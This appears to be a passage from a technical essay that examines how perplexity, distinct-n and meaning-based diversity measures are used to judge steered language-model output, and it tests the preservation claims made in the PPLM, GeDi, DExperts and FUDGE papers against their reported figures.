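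In Sui's study, higher perplexity was associated with slightly higher quality. The average correlations were 0.07 for human text and 0.11 for model text, but the quality scores came from a model trained on expert preferences, not from human readers. In about a third of the model-dataset combinations, quality rose with surprise up to a point and then declined. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) found an even weaker relationship among 8,005 conference papers, with correlations between perplexity and reviewers' ratings as low as 0.03, which explains about a thousandth of the variation in ratings.

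*A Probability--Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) gives a theoretical reason why higher-quality text may have lower probability in some models. Alignment here means changing a model so that it favours texts with a high reward, a numerical stand-in for quality. Large samples of text from the aligned model tend to have about the same average log-probability under that model. If one sample has a lower probability than another under the base model, its reward must therefore be higher to make up the difference. Exact conditioning has the same form, with $p(a \mid x)$ in place of the reward, so texts that fit the attribute better can be less probable under the base model.

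It is also easy to match the perplexity of human text, the goal that Holtzman and colleagues recommend, with nonsense. In *MAUVE*, Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) built a decoder that chooses the first 15 per cent of tokens at random, then picks the rest to bring the running perplexity as close as possible to that of human text. The resulting nonsense came within 0.05 of human perplexity, while ordinary nucleus sampling was off by 1.54.

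Across eight ordinary combinations of GPT-2 models and sampling methods, however, closeness to the perplexity of human text had a rank correlation with human judgements of 0.81 for how human the text seemed, 0.74 for how sensible it was and 0.64 for how interesting it was. Eight systems are too few to estimate these correlations precisely.

### When a rise is still a warning

Very high perplexity often indicates broken text. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples of nonsensical continuations breaks down into misspelled names and fragments of email addresses. Its log-probability of −229 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2,000 over 30 tokens. A large rise is worth investigating, particularly if neither a rare attribute nor an unfamiliar style can explain it.

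For common attributes, it is possible to calculate how much of a rise exact conditioning could cause. Suppose that a share $t$ of the base model's outputs lacks the attribute, and that somebody discards them. If the mean perplexity per text was $m$ before, the mean for the remaining texts, $m_a$, cannot exceed

$$m_a \leq \frac{m - t}{1 - t}$$

because every discarded text had a perplexity of at least 1. This limit holds for any evaluator.

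In the DExperts toxicity test, unsteered GPT-2 had a mean perplexity of 25.45. If the risk was the same for every prompt, its toxicity probability implies that about 2.9 per cent of its continuations were toxic, and discarding them could raise the mean to 26.2 at most. DExperts had a mean of 32.41, although it didn't remove all the toxicity. The limit would be higher if the toxicity was concentrated in a few prompts, but the size of the gap suggests that DExperts also changed how GPT-2 wrote when its text was already harmless.

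The limit is much less useful for rare attributes. In the FUDGE test, human raters judged 16 per cent of unsteered GPT-2's outputs to be on topic, so exact conditioning could in principle raise its mean perplexity from 37.1 to as much as 227. FUDGE's mean perplexity of 40.7 is far below that, and we cannot tell from the rise alone whether its writing got worse or merely moved to subjects that GPT predicts less well.

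## Why can distinct-n stay level when the texts say the same thing?

Distinct-n catches loops and copied sentences, but it compares only words. A system that gives five different answers can have the same score as one that rewords a single answer five times. Here are two invented sets of replies to "Are you coming to the party?":

| Five meanings | One meaning |
|---|---|
| Yes, I'll bring cake. | No, I can't come. |
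| Only if Anna goes. | Sadly, I'll miss it. |
| No, I hate parties. | I won't be there. |
| Wasn't that last week? | Count me out, sorry. |
| I don't know yet. | Afraid that's not possible. |

Each set has 20 words if we ignore punctuation and count contractions as one word. The only repeated word in each set is *I*, so distinct-1 is 19/20, or 0.95, for both. Each reply has three word pairs, and no pair occurs twice within a set, so distinct-2 is 15/20, or 0.75, for both. The scores are equal even though the five replies in the right-hand column all say the same thing.

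The sets differ in *content diversity* (the range of meanings) but not in *form diversity* (the range of wordings). Outputs that differ in wording but converge on a few meanings show *semantic collapse*. Expressing a new meaning almost always takes different words, so a low distinct-n is fairly good evidence that a system's outputs cover few meanings. A high distinct-n is weak evidence that they cover many, because the same message is easy to reword.

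### Testing the measures

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, test diversity measures by producing sets of texts with a setting that controls their diversity, scoring each set with the measure, and computing Spearman's rank correlation between setting and score. The correlation is 1 if the scores put the sets in the same order as the setting, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

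The decoding test varied the temperature of language models from 0.2 to 1.2. The models wrote ten responses at a time, finishing short stories, replying to Reddit comments or continuing three words from a film script. In the content test, crowd workers each wrote five responses that were as different as possible, then chose one and reworded it five times without changing its content. This produced 100 varied sets and 100 reworded sets for every task.

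The table gives the correlations for stories, Reddit replies and film lines, in that order. Tevet and Berant averaged distinct-n over sequences of one to five words. Sentence-BERT is a neural network that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that similar sentences get similar lists. The human scores come from crowd workers who rated the diversity of whole sets.

| Measure | Decoding test | Content test |
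|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.76 / 0.89 / 0.91 | 0.57 / 0.34 / 0.33 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.65 / 0.80 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.59 / 0.68 |
| Human ratings | 0.69 / 0.81 / 0.79 | 0.85 / 0.63 / 0.78 |

Distinct-n followed temperature more closely than the other two measures but was the worst at detecting differences in content. For the film lines, the best possible cut-off on distinct-n separated the varied sets from the reworded ones 68 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for human ratings and 50 per cent for guessing.

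Tevet and Berant then collected 6,000 sets and selected 3,000 in which the varied and reworded sets had about the same distinct-n. On a sample of these, human ratings still correlated with content diversity at 0.70 to 0.84, and Sentence-BERT at 0.60 to 0.75. People can therefore see differences in meaning that do not show up in distinct-n.

The content test is deliberately hard for distinct-n because the workers were trying to vary their wording. A language model that converges on one meaning may also converge on one phrasing, which would lower distinct-n. The test shows that distinct-n can fail to detect when texts converge on one meaning, but not how often this happens with machine-written text.

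Tevet and Berant also concluded that temperature mostly changes form, since word-based measures correlated with it more strongly than human ratings did. In one example, the model had to finish a story in which a man calls the authorities about a fire next door. At a temperature of 0.25, its usual ending was "It was a fire." At 1.1 it sometimes still wrote that, but it also wrote "It turned out to be a mechanic," which adds new words but is not a sensible new ending.

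This conclusion is less secure than the result of the content test. When people compared two sets side by side instead of rating each one separately, they picked the set generated at the higher temperature 88 to 90 per cent of the time, about as often as distinct-n scored it higher. Part of the original gap may therefore exist because it is hard to give a set of texts an absolute score.

In pilot studies, human raters gave low diversity ratings to sets of responses that were varied but badly written, so Tevet and Berant had raters judge quality separately and then told them to ignore it when rating diversity. Raters also found it difficult to assess more than ten responses at once, so the pools of 25 continuations used in the DExperts tests would have been too large.

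### The ceiling on short outputs

A ten-word line cannot score above 0.8 on distinct-3, because it contains only eight triples. In general, a text of $L$ words has

$$\text{distinct-}n \;\leq\; \frac{L - n + 1}{L} = 1 - \frac{n-1}{L}$$

The same limit applies to a pool of texts, where $L$ is their average length. The replies about the party had four words each, so their distinct-2 could not exceed 0.75. Both sets reached this maximum, so no other four-word replies could have scored higher, whatever their content.

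In Yang and Klein's couplet test, each output was a single line of verse. A nine-word line contains only seven triples of consecutive words, so its distinct-3 cannot exceed 7/9, or 0.78. Unsteered GPT-2 scored 0.77, the fine-tuned model, PPLM and FUDGE all scored 0.78, and Shakespeare scored 0.79. If no triple recurred, average line lengths of 8.7 to 9.5 words would account for this whole range. Distinct-3 was therefore close to a measure of line length. Distinct-1 and distinct-2 had more room to vary. Distinct-1 ranged from 0.35 for GPT-2 to 0.44 for Shakespeare, and distinct-2 from 0.74 to 0.81.

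For DExperts, the ceiling for distinct-3 has to be estimated. Liu and colleagues limited outputs to 20 tokens, and the continuations in their detoxification example have 15 to 20 words when split at spaces. If the average output is in that range, the ceiling is between 0.87 and 0.90, though it could be lower because some outputs may have ended early. Unsteered GPT-2 scored 0.85, which is 94 to 98 per cent of the estimated ceiling.

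A comparison with longer texts supports this estimate. In Dathathri and colleagues' topic test, unsteered GPT-2 wrote outputs of about 80 tokens and had a distinct-2 of 0.79 and a distinct-3 of 0.93. Triples should score higher because a three-word sequence is less likely to recur than a two-word one. In the DExperts toxicity test, both scores were 0.85. At 17 words per output, the ceiling is 0.94 for pairs but only 0.88 for triples, which would cancel most of the difference.

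DExperts had a distinct-3 of 0.84 in that test, 0.01 below GPT-2. In a pool of 25 outputs of 17 words each, a difference of 0.01 corresponds to about four more repeated triples. Outputs that were about one and a half words shorter on average could also produce this difference without any more repetition.

Distinct-3 can still fall below the ceiling. A version of DExperts with only an anti-expert scored 0.73 on the same prompts. A score close to the maximum therefore rules out extensive copying within a pool, but 25 rewordings of one idea could also score that high.

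### Length pulls in two directions

A longer output has a higher maximum possible distinct-3 but usually a lower distinct-1, because common words such as *the* and *of* keep recurring. In *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022) took samples of 2,000 sentences from film subtitles and found that distinct-1 fell sharply as the sentences got longer. It also fell in artificial text in which each word's probability was the same at every length, so distinct-1 can fall even when the way the text is written doesn't change. Psychologists had noticed the same problem when they used such ratios to study children's language, since each extra word a child speaks adds to the total but adds to the number of different words only if it is new.

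Liu, Sabour and colleagues proposed dividing by the number of different words that one would expect in a text of that length. To calculate this number, they assume that all $V$ words in the vocabulary are equally likely. The chance that a particular word is still missing after $C$ words is then $\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^C$, so the expected number of different words is $V$ times the chance that a word is present. If the text contains $N$ different words, the corrected score is

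$$\frac{N}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

In a test on everyday conversations, one dialogue system's replies averaged 9.33 words, or about 54,000 words over the 5,800 test examples. With a vocabulary of 30,522 words, the formula divides by about 25,300 instead of 54,000, which raises the score from 2.38 to 5.09 per cent.

The correction can separate systems that score the same on the original measure. Two of the ten systems in this test had a distinct-1 of 2.35 per cent, but their replies averaged 8.67 and 9.93 words. Their corrected scores were 4.80 and 5.23 per cent, and human raters also found the longer replies more diverse. Across the ten systems, the rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.42 to 0.62, but on film subtitles it rose only from 0.62 to 0.65. Ten systems are too few to say precisely how much the correction helps. Liu, Sabour and colleagues also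 found that the correction failed on text from Twitter, where the corrected score still declined with length. They suspect that people who write under a length limit pack more information into fewer words.

The correction would hardly change the results of most steering tests because their pools are much smaller. For a pool of 425 words, the formula gives an expected count of 422 different words, so the corrected score is less than 1 per cent above the original. Real text of that length contains many repeats, but the formula doesn't account for them because it treats *the* and *refrigerator* as equally likely. The simplest safeguard is to compare outputs of equal length and report the average length with the score.

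Differences in length might explain an odd result in the DExperts sentiment test. When steering towards positive text with only an anti-expert, DExperts had a higher distinct-1 than GPT-2 (0.65 against 0.58) but a lower distinct-3 (0.78 against 0.84). Shorter outputs would produce this pattern because they repeat common words less often and have a lower maximum distinct-3. The results table doesn't list output lengths, so this explanation is a guess.

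Length also matters when researchers train models to give more diverse responses. In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) reimplemented a method that pairs a model's responses and trains the model to prefer the more diverse one, as measured by entropy. The preferred responses averaged about 50 words shorter than the rejected ones, so training on them could teach the model to write less. When the researchers limited the difference within each pair to five words, the average difference fell to about one word. They also compared entropy with several diversity measures that need less computation. The type-token ratio had the highest correlation with entropy, at only 0.20. A model that becomes more diverse by one measure may therefore show little change by another.

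### The number and choice of outputs

Distinct-n also tends to fall as a pool grows, because each new text can repeat n-grams from the earlier ones. Dathathri and colleagues compared PPLM with CTRL, the model trained with codes for different kinds of text, using three PPLM outputs for each prompt but only one CTRL output. CTRL had a distinct-2 of 0.84, against 0.80 for PPLM with reranking, and they attribute CTRL's higher scores to its smaller number of samples.

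A small pool can also hide a severe loss of variety. Suppose that a system can write only $m$ different texts in response to a prompt, that all of them are equally likely, and that they have no words in common. Among $k$ outputs, the expected share of different texts is

$$\frac{m}{k}\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^{k}\right]$$

If the system knows only 100 texts, the share of distinct texts is 98 per cent in a pool of 5 outputs, 89 per cent in a pool of 25, and 75 per cent in a pool of 60. With 1,000 outputs it is 10 per cent, and the repetition is obvious. Distinct-n falls in the same proportion, so this system would lose only about a tenth of its score in a pool of 25.

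Which outputs are pooled matters as much as how many. Liu and colleagues computed distinct-n over the 25 continuations of each prompt and averaged the results over all prompts. If a system ignored the prompts and always gave the same 25 continuations, this average would be no lower than if it wrote new ones for every prompt. Pooling outputs from different prompts would expose the copying, but it would also include variety that comes from the prompts. A system could then look diverse even if it always wrote nearly the same thing for a given prompt.

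Some systems remove repetitive texts before anyone computes the score, as the full version of PPLM does when it discards candidates with a low average distinct-n. Dathathri and colleagues introduced this filter to avoid repetitive, low-quality text, and applied it to unsteered GPT-2 as well. These are the distinct-1, distinct-2 and distinct-3 scores in their sentiment test:

| System | Single sample | After filtering and reranking |
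|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 0.37 / 0.75 / 0.86 | 0.37 / 0.76 / 0.87 |
| PPLM | 0.33 / 0.70 / 0.86 | 0.36 / 0.77 / 0.91 |

Without the filter, steering reduced distinct-2 from 0.75 to 0.70. With the filter, PPLM scored 0.77, slightly above both versions of GPT-2. In the topic test, the filter raised PPLM's distinct-2 by less, from 0.78 to 0.80.

The filtered scores fairly describe what a user of the full system would see, but they are poor evidence that steering itself preserves diversity, because the system selected its outputs with nearly the same measure that the evaluation applied. Giving GPT-2 the same filter doesn't completely solve this problem. If steering makes more candidates repetitive, the same threshold will discard more of PPLM's candidates than of GPT-2's. The share of discarded candidates would be a useful measure of how much repetition steering causes.

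### Broken text can look diverse

A system can also raise its distinct-n by writing nonsense. PPLM's results in the DExperts sentiment test may be an example:

| System | Mean perplexity | Distinct-1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 29.28 | 0.58 / 0.84 / 0.84 |
| PPLM, positive | 142.11 | 0.62 / 0.86 / 0.85 |
| PPLM, negative | 181.78 | 0.63 / 0.87 / 0.86 |

PPLM scored higher than GPT-2 on all three diversity measures, although its perplexity was five to six times GPT-2's. Someone who looked only at distinct-n would conclude that PPLM had made GPT-2's output more diverse.

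Very rare breakdowns could explain the perplexity but not the increase in distinct-1. In a pool of 425 words, an increase from 0.58 to 0.62 means 17 more distinct words, which is the length of one output. At least one output in 25 would have to be broken, even if every word in it were new to the pool and the output it replaced had added none. The actual share would probably have to be higher, since ordinary outputs do add new words. Alternatively, PPLM may have made many outputs slightly more unusual or slightly shorter, which would also raise distinct-1.

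Text with high perplexity and high distinct-n can still be fluent. In Dathathri and colleagues' sentiment test, the version of GPT-2 fine-tuned by reinforcement learning had a mean perplexity of 217.3, five times that of unsteered GPT-2, and a distinct-2 of 0.91, compared with 0.75. Yet annotators rated its fluency 3.31 out of 5, not far below GPT-2's 3.54. Unusual writing and nonsense can both get high scores on these two metrics, so somebody has to read a sample of the outputs to tell them apart.

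### Measuring differences in meaning

The most common alternatives to distinct-n compare *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that networks such as Sentence-BERT assign to sentences. If $\mathrm{sim}(x_i, x_j)$ is the similarity of two outputs, the average over all pairs in a set of $k$ outputs is

$$\frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{sim}(x_i, x_j)$$

and a lower average means more diversity. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2024), in *Improving Diversity of Commonsense Generation by Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, used two measures of this kind alongside word-based ones. In one of their tasks, GPT-3.5 had to write several sentences that each contained a given set of concepts, such as *dog*, *frisbee*, *throw* and *catch*. With an ordinary prompt, its sentences were much alike. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala then told the model to write different sentences, asked for more if it repeated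 itself exactly, and selected the set that scored highest on a diversity measure.

| Sentences by | Distinct-4 (higher is more diverse) | Embedding similarity (lower is more diverse) | BERTScore similarity (lower is more diverse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.0 | 67.3 | 60.6 |
| GPT-3.5, ordinary prompt | 53.7 | 93.3 | 88.7 |
| GPT-3.5, diversified | 88.5 | 83.5 | 66.2 |

Their method closed 93 per cent of the gap between the model and people when measured by distinct-4, but only 38 per cent when measured by embedding similarity. This is what one would expect if the model had mainly learned to vary its wording. BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual tokens, gives 80 per cent, so two measures that are both meant to capture meaning differ widely on the same sentences.

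In another task from Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, the model described the relationship between two concepts. GPT-3.5 with an ordinary prompt had a distinct-4 of 83.2, close to the human score of 85.6, but its embedding similarity was 75.7, against 56.8 for people. Self-BLEU, which counts overlapping word sequences between pairs of sentences and uses no embeddings, also detected the problem. With sequences of up to four words, it was 37.3 for the model and 8.7 for people, where a lower value means less overlap. Self-BLEU was computed within each set of answers, but distinct-4 was computed over the whole collection, so the variety of the concepts may have hidden the repetition within each set. The problem would then lie largely in which texts were pooled to compute distinct-4.

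Embedding measures can also be wrong. Sentences on the same subject often have similar embeddings even when they express opposite opinions, such as "I love the new bridge" and "I hate the new bridge", which is a serious weakness when the attribute is sentiment. Average similarity can also hide groups. If ten outputs fall into two groups of five, with a similarity of 1 within each group and 0 between them, the average over the 45 pairs is 0.44, the same as for ten outputs that all differ moderately from one another.

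Other measures test whether pairs of outputs mean the same thing. One method uses a classifier for *entailment*, which predicts whether one statement follows from another, and counts two texts as equivalent if each follows from the other. This separates love from hate, but it can be too strict. "I can't come because I have to work" entails "I can't come", but not the reverse, so the method would treat them as different although both decline the invitation. It is also hard to apply to a 20-token output that breaks off in mid-sentence, because a fragment may not state anything.

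*NoveltyBench*, a test from 2025, puts two outputs in the same group if a person who had seen one would gain little from seeing the other. According to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), the test's developers labelled 1,100 pairs of outputs this way and used 1,000 of them to train a classifier. The diversity score is the number of groups among the outputs for one prompt. According to *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025), a model must produce ten outputs per prompt at a temperature of 1, so the score runs from 1 to 10. By this measure, the replies about the party would ideally score 5 in the left-hand column and 1 in the right-hand one.

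Mistakes by the classifier would pull such scores towards the middle. Suppose a program compares each new output with one member of every existing group, and each comparison has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong. Ten outputs with the same meaning would then form about 1.6 groups on average instead of one, because a single mistake can start a new group. Ten outputs with different meanings would form about seven groups instead of ten, because a single false match puts an output in an existing group. A system that had lost much of its variety would therefore seem closer to a varied one than it was.

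Measures of meaning also need a quality check, because a meaningless output differs from every sensible one and can form a group of its own. *NoveltyBench* therefore scores quality separately.

### What is known about chat models and weighted decoding

The clearest evidence of lost diversity comes from models trained further to follow instructions and satisfy users. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) tested 20 leading models, which produced significantly less variety than human writers. Larger models were often less diverse than smaller ones from the same family. Asking a model for another answer while its earlier answers were still in its context could increase variety, so the model could still produce at least some of the missing answers. Deshpande and colleagues cite several other studies in which this kind of training reduced diversity.

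These findings do not show that weighted decoding causes semantic collapse. Chat training can make a model favour certain answers to every request, whereas weighted decoding steers a model towards one attribute at a time. The base models in the main tests of DExperts, GeDi and FUDGE also had no chat training.

But the original steering papers do not show that meaning stayed diverse either. The PPLM, FUDGE and DExperts papers measure diversity only with distinct-n, and the GeDi experiments did not measure it with distinct-n or a measure of meaning. The distinct-n scores for DExperts would be much the same whether its 25 continuations developed 25 ideas or reworded a few.

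The DExperts paper shows that distinct-n can stay level when texts narrow to one subject. Liu and colleagues also generated text directly from their sentiment experts, copies of GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews. They observed that these models tended to turn every continuation towards films, even though the prompts came from ordinary web pages. Yet the positive expert scored 0.59, 0.86 and 0.85 on distinct-1, distinct-2 and distinct-3, and the negative expert 0.60, 0.86 and 0.85, all slightly higher than the scores of unsteered GPT-2. This is possible because 25 remarks about films can use as many different words as 25 remarks about anything else.

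DExperts combines these experts with the base model, which should make the output less likely to drift towards films, but distinct-n doesn't measure how much less likely. A measure of meaning could. However, sentiment is part of what a text says, so a system that writes only positive continuations must lose the negative ones. A drop in the number of meanings is a sign of damage only if it is larger than the attribute requires.

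## How did the numbers become claims that the base model is preserved?

The PPLM, GeDi, DExperts and FUDGE papers all make some form of *preservation claim*, a statement that steering leaves the base model's fluency, quality or diversity intact. None of them directly measures the distance between steered and unsteered text in its main results. They base their claims on perplexity, distinct-n and human ratings, and FUDGE also gives a mathematical argument.

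### When perplexity and readers disagree

Two parts of PPLM, the KL penalty and the averaging with the unaltered distribution, are meant to protect fluency. According to Dathathri and colleagues, they keep fluency "at or near the level of the unconditional language model". The human ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, test this claim. For both GPT-2 and PPLM, the rows with reranking give ratings for the best of several candidates.

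| PPLM test | Mean perplexity, GPT-2 → PPLM | Human fluency, GPT-2 → PPLM |
|---|---|---|
| Topics, single sample | 39.85 → 43.62 | 3.60 → 3.39 |
| Topics, with reranking | 38.39 → 44.04 | 3.68 → 3.52 |
| Sentiment, single sample | 42.1 → 41.8 | 3.54 → 2.79 |
| Sentiment, with reranking | 44.6 → 46.6 | 3.65 → 3.29 |

For topics, Dathathri and colleagues report similar diversity and "minimal degradation" in perplexity and fluency, which is a fair description. With 420 outputs per system, the drops of 0.21 and 0.16 in the ratings are probably real, but they are small.

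In the sentiment test, by contrast, steering without reranking left perplexity level while the fluency rating fell by three quarters of a point, so perplexity alone would not have revealed the damage. Distinct-1 and distinct-2 also fell, so PPLM's text may have been more repetitive, and repetition lowers perplexity enough to hide other faults.

Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge this decrease in their text. They write that the full system with reranking retains fluency similar to GPT-2's. Its fluency rating of 3.29 is 0.25 below that of a single GPT-2 sample and 0.36 below that of GPT-2 with the same reranking, which is the fairer comparison. With only 90 outputs per system, the standard error of the 0.36 difference is about 0.16.

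In their conclusion, Dathathri and colleagues drop these qualifications and credit PPLM with controlling text "while maintaining fluency". They correctly point out that users can recover the original model exactly by turning the strength of control down to zero, but at that setting PPLM doesn't steer at all. Their experiments support a narrower claim, that topic control slightly reduces fluency at the chosen strength and sentiment control reduces it more.

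Perplexity can also rise when readers see no loss of fluency. FUDGE raised it from 37.1 to 40.7 on topic control, yet raters scored FUDGE's text as more fluent than GPT-2's. Positive steering with DExperts raised mean perplexity by 57 per cent, from 29.28 to 45.83, but when Liu and colleagues had people compare continuations of negative prompts, the raters found the positively steered text more fluent than GPT-2's.

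### Linguistic quality without a test of diversity

Krause and colleagues limit their claim to quality. They write that GeDi makes GPT-2 XL less toxic "without sacrificing linguistic quality", and support this with human ratings of 100 samples per system. Unsteered GPT-2 XL averaged 3.23 for quality on a scale of 1 to 4. GeDi averaged 3.44 with a guiding model trained partly as a classifier and 3.25 with one trained only to predict text. Toxicity, on a scale of 1 to 3, fell from 1.45 to 1.17 with the first guiding model and to 1.13 with the second.

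The ratings are consistent with the claim, but a sample of this size could miss a modest loss. Krause and colleagues give no standard deviations. If the ratings had one of 0.8, the 95 per cent margin of error on a difference between two systems would be about 0.22 points. The topic test gives a slightly less favourable picture, because GeDi's quality rating was lower than GPT-2 XL's on all four topics:

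| Topic | Relevance (1 to 5), GPT-2 XL → GeDi | Quality (1 to 4), GPT-2 XL → GeDi |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 1.95 → 4.41 | 3.44 → 3.21 |
| Science and technology | 1.97 → 3.45 | 3.63 → 3.58 |
| Sports | 1.31 → 3.81 | 3.49 → 3.44 |
| World | 2.75 → 3.99 | 3.44 → 3.39 |

The average loss is about 0.1 points, which is small compared with the gain in relevance. Krause and colleagues call the quality "similar", which describes these numbers more accurately than "without sacrificing".

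The GeDi paper's sentiment test measured a change that perplexity and distinct-n could easily miss. Annotators rated how book-like the text was when the systems continued book chapters, and GPT-2 XL scored 4.18 out of 5. With the guide trained partly as a classifier, GeDi scored 4.19 for positive steering and 4.02 for negative, so the text still read like a book. With the other guide, negative steering scored only 3.62, and annotators thought 16 per cent of its texts resembled film reviews, compared with 3 per cent for GPT-2 XL. The guides had learned sentiment from film reviews, and some features of those reviews evidently carried over into the steered text.

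None of these experiments tests whether GeDi can write varied continuations of the same prompt, because greedy decoding gave each system only one text per prompt. Krause and colleagues don't claim that GeDi preserves this diversity.

The repetition penalty is probably one reason GeDi's perplexity was so high, at 60.03, when Liu and colleagues sampled from it. Another likely reason is the exponent $\omega$, which they set to the recommended value of 30. If the guide gives one token a 99 per cent chance of belonging to the wanted class and another 90 per cent, Bayes' rule raises the first token's probability relative to the second by a factor of 1.1. Raising this to the 30th power makes the factor about 17. Greedy decoding uses only the most probable token, but sampling draws from the whole distorted distribution, so good ratings for greedy text don't guarantee good sampled text.

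### "Fully preserving output diversity"

The DExperts paper contains the table that later work on detoxification copied most directly. In it, DAPT is GPT-2 trained further on the least toxic documents of a web corpus. The non-toxic expert is the model DExperts uses as a guide, here generating text on its own. The version with only an anti-expert uses GPT-2 itself as the expert.

| System | Mean perplexity | Distinct-1 / 2 / 3 | Toxicity probability | Average maximum toxicity |
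|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 25.45 | 0.58 / 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.520 | 0.527 |
| DExperts, large experts | 32.41 | 0.58 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.128 | 0.314 |
| DExperts, medium experts | 32.51 | 0.57 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.125 | 0.307 |
| DExperts, small experts | 38.20 | 0.56 / 0.82 / 0.83 | 0.118 | 0.302 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 52.02 | 0.58 / 0.80 / 0.73 | 0.191 | 0.352 |
| GeDi | 60.03 | 0.62 / 0.84 / 0.83 | 0.217 | 0.363 |
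| DAPT | 31.21 | 0.57 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.360 | 0.428 |
| Non-toxic expert | 40.61 | 0.58 / 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.464 | 0.485 |
| PPLM (10% of prompts) | 32.58 | 0.58 / 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.518 | 0.520 |

Liu and colleagues describe the medium and large versions of DExperts as "among the most fluent controllable generation methods, while fully preserving output diversity". The table supports the fluency claim, which compares DExperts with other methods. In the conclusion, however, they write of "preserving the fluency and diversity of generated text", which implies a comparison with GPT-2. Perplexity, the paper's measure of fluency, worsened from 25.45 to 32.41.

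The human evaluation supports the fluency claim better. For each of 240 pairs of continuations, three raters chose the more fluent text or called the two equal, and overall they rated DExperts as fluent as GPT-2. This test also has limited precision. If 60 per cent of the pairs had a winner, it could miss a gap of about ten percentage points in either direction by chance. The continuations were also at most 20 tokens long, so the raters could not have noticed problems that develop later in a text.

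The claim that DExperts fully preserves diversity rests on distinct-n scores within 0.01 of GPT-2's. But the non-toxic expert, a separate model fine-tuned on online comments, has scores of 0.58, 0.86 and 0.86, equal to or slightly above GPT-2's. By the same standard, replacing GPT-2 with this expert would also fully preserve diversity. The data support only the narrower claim that, within 25 short continuations of a prompt, DExperts reuses words and phrases about as rarely as GPT-2 does. Showing that diversity is fully preserved would also require evidence about meanings and subjects.

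The measures do detect larger changes. With only an anti-expert, distinct-3 fell to 0.73 and perplexity doubled, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge a loss of both fluency and diversity. They also describe a trade-off between fluency and the strength of control. For sentiment, they chose $\alpha = \pm 3.2$ because beyond that point larger losses of fluency brought smaller gains in control. Both statements fit poorly with their introduction, where they promise control "without sacrificing generation fluency or diversity".

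They also steered Ada, a version of GPT-3, through an interface that showed only the 100 most probable tokens at each step. Average maximum toxicity fell from 0.525 to 0.293. They reported only toxicity for this model, so the results don't show whether its fluency and diversity were preserved.

### The argument from Bayes' rule

Yang and Klein report that FUDGE preserves "high quality and diversity" on topics. They also argue on theoretical grounds that it preserves the base model's distribution, P(X), "as much as possible" because it closely follows Bayes' rule.

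To see how much this argument can establish, write $B(x_{1:i})$ for the classifier's estimate after $i$ tokens. If FUDGE considered every token and sampled without truncation, it would give a text of $n$ tokens the probability

$$q(x) = p(x) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{B(x_{1:i})}{Z_i} \qquad Z_i = \sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<i})\, B(x_{<i}, v)$$

Here $Z_i$ is the classifier's average estimate once the next token is known. For a perfect classifier, this average equals its current estimate, so $Z_{i+1} = B(x_{1:i})$. Almost everything in the product then cancels, leaving the exact conditional distribution, $p(x)\,P(a \mid x)/P(a)$.

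A learned classifier is not guaranteed to be consistent in this way, and each mismatch leaves a factor of $B(x_{1:i})/Z_{i+1}$ in the product. Suppose that at every step of an 80-token text, the current estimate is 10 per cent higher than the average estimate one token later. The 79 leftover factors would make the text about 1,900 times as probable as it should be. This is an extreme case, since errors in different directions partly cancel, but Bayes' rule alone does not limit how large the error can get.

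The topic test departs from Bayes' rule in another way. Each topic is a list of $N$ words, and Yang and Klein treat a text as being on topic if it contains all of $\lambda$ words drawn at random from the list. They then add the average log-probability of this event to the base model's logits:

$$\frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P(w_j \mid x_{1:i})$$

FUDGE averages the logarithms of the words' chances, which can favour a different token than averaging the chances themselves. For example, if one of two words must appear, one candidate token might give them chances of 0.9 and 0.001, while another gives both a chance of 0.1. If the word is chosen at random, the first candidate succeeds 45 per cent of the time and the second 10 per cent. But averaging the logarithms gives scores equivalent to 0.03 and 0.1, so FUDGE would favour the second. $\lambda$, which Yang and Klein set to 4 after tests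 on a separate fantasy topic, also acts much like a strength parameter, because doubling it doubles everything that FUDGE adds to the logits.

The FUDGE paper also argues that its method "does not touch the original P(X)" and so largely avoids the problems of fine-tuning. FUDGE leaves GPT-2's parameters alone but changes the distribution of the text, which is the purpose of steering. The paper's simple weighted-decoding baseline also left the parameters alone, yet it often ended up repeating its word list.

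The human ratings are stronger evidence. Three workers assessed each of 420 pairs of outputs, deciding which was on topic and rating the fluency of both from 1 to 5.

| FUDGE compared with | On topic, other system / FUDGE | Fluency, other system / FUDGE |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 16% / 78% | 4.11 / 4.30 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 24% / 76% | 3.95 / 4.22 |
| Simple weighted decoding | 49% / 75% | 2.50 / 4.21 |
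| PPLM | 45% / 74% | 4.05 / 4.16 |

Readers evidently did not find FUDGE's text less fluent than GPT-2's. FUDGE's advantage in fluency may come partly from the study design, because the same workers judged topic and fluency and may have rated texts with a clear subject as more fluent. Distinct-2 fell slightly, from 0.78 to 0.75, so it is still accurate to call diversity "high".

Yang and Klein acknowledge that quality suffers for the couplets, where the average grammaticality score fell from 0.52 to 0.44. For translation, they considered perplexity and distinct-n less relevant and used BLEU to compare the output with human translations. With a translation model fine-tuned on similar conversations, FUDGE raised the formality score from 0.41 to 0.48, while BLEU hardly changed, from 22.03 to 22.18. This supports the specific claim that the translations preserved meaning about as well as before.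 However, many of FUDGE's changes only corrected punctuation or capitalization, so they were often unlikely to alter the meaning anyway.

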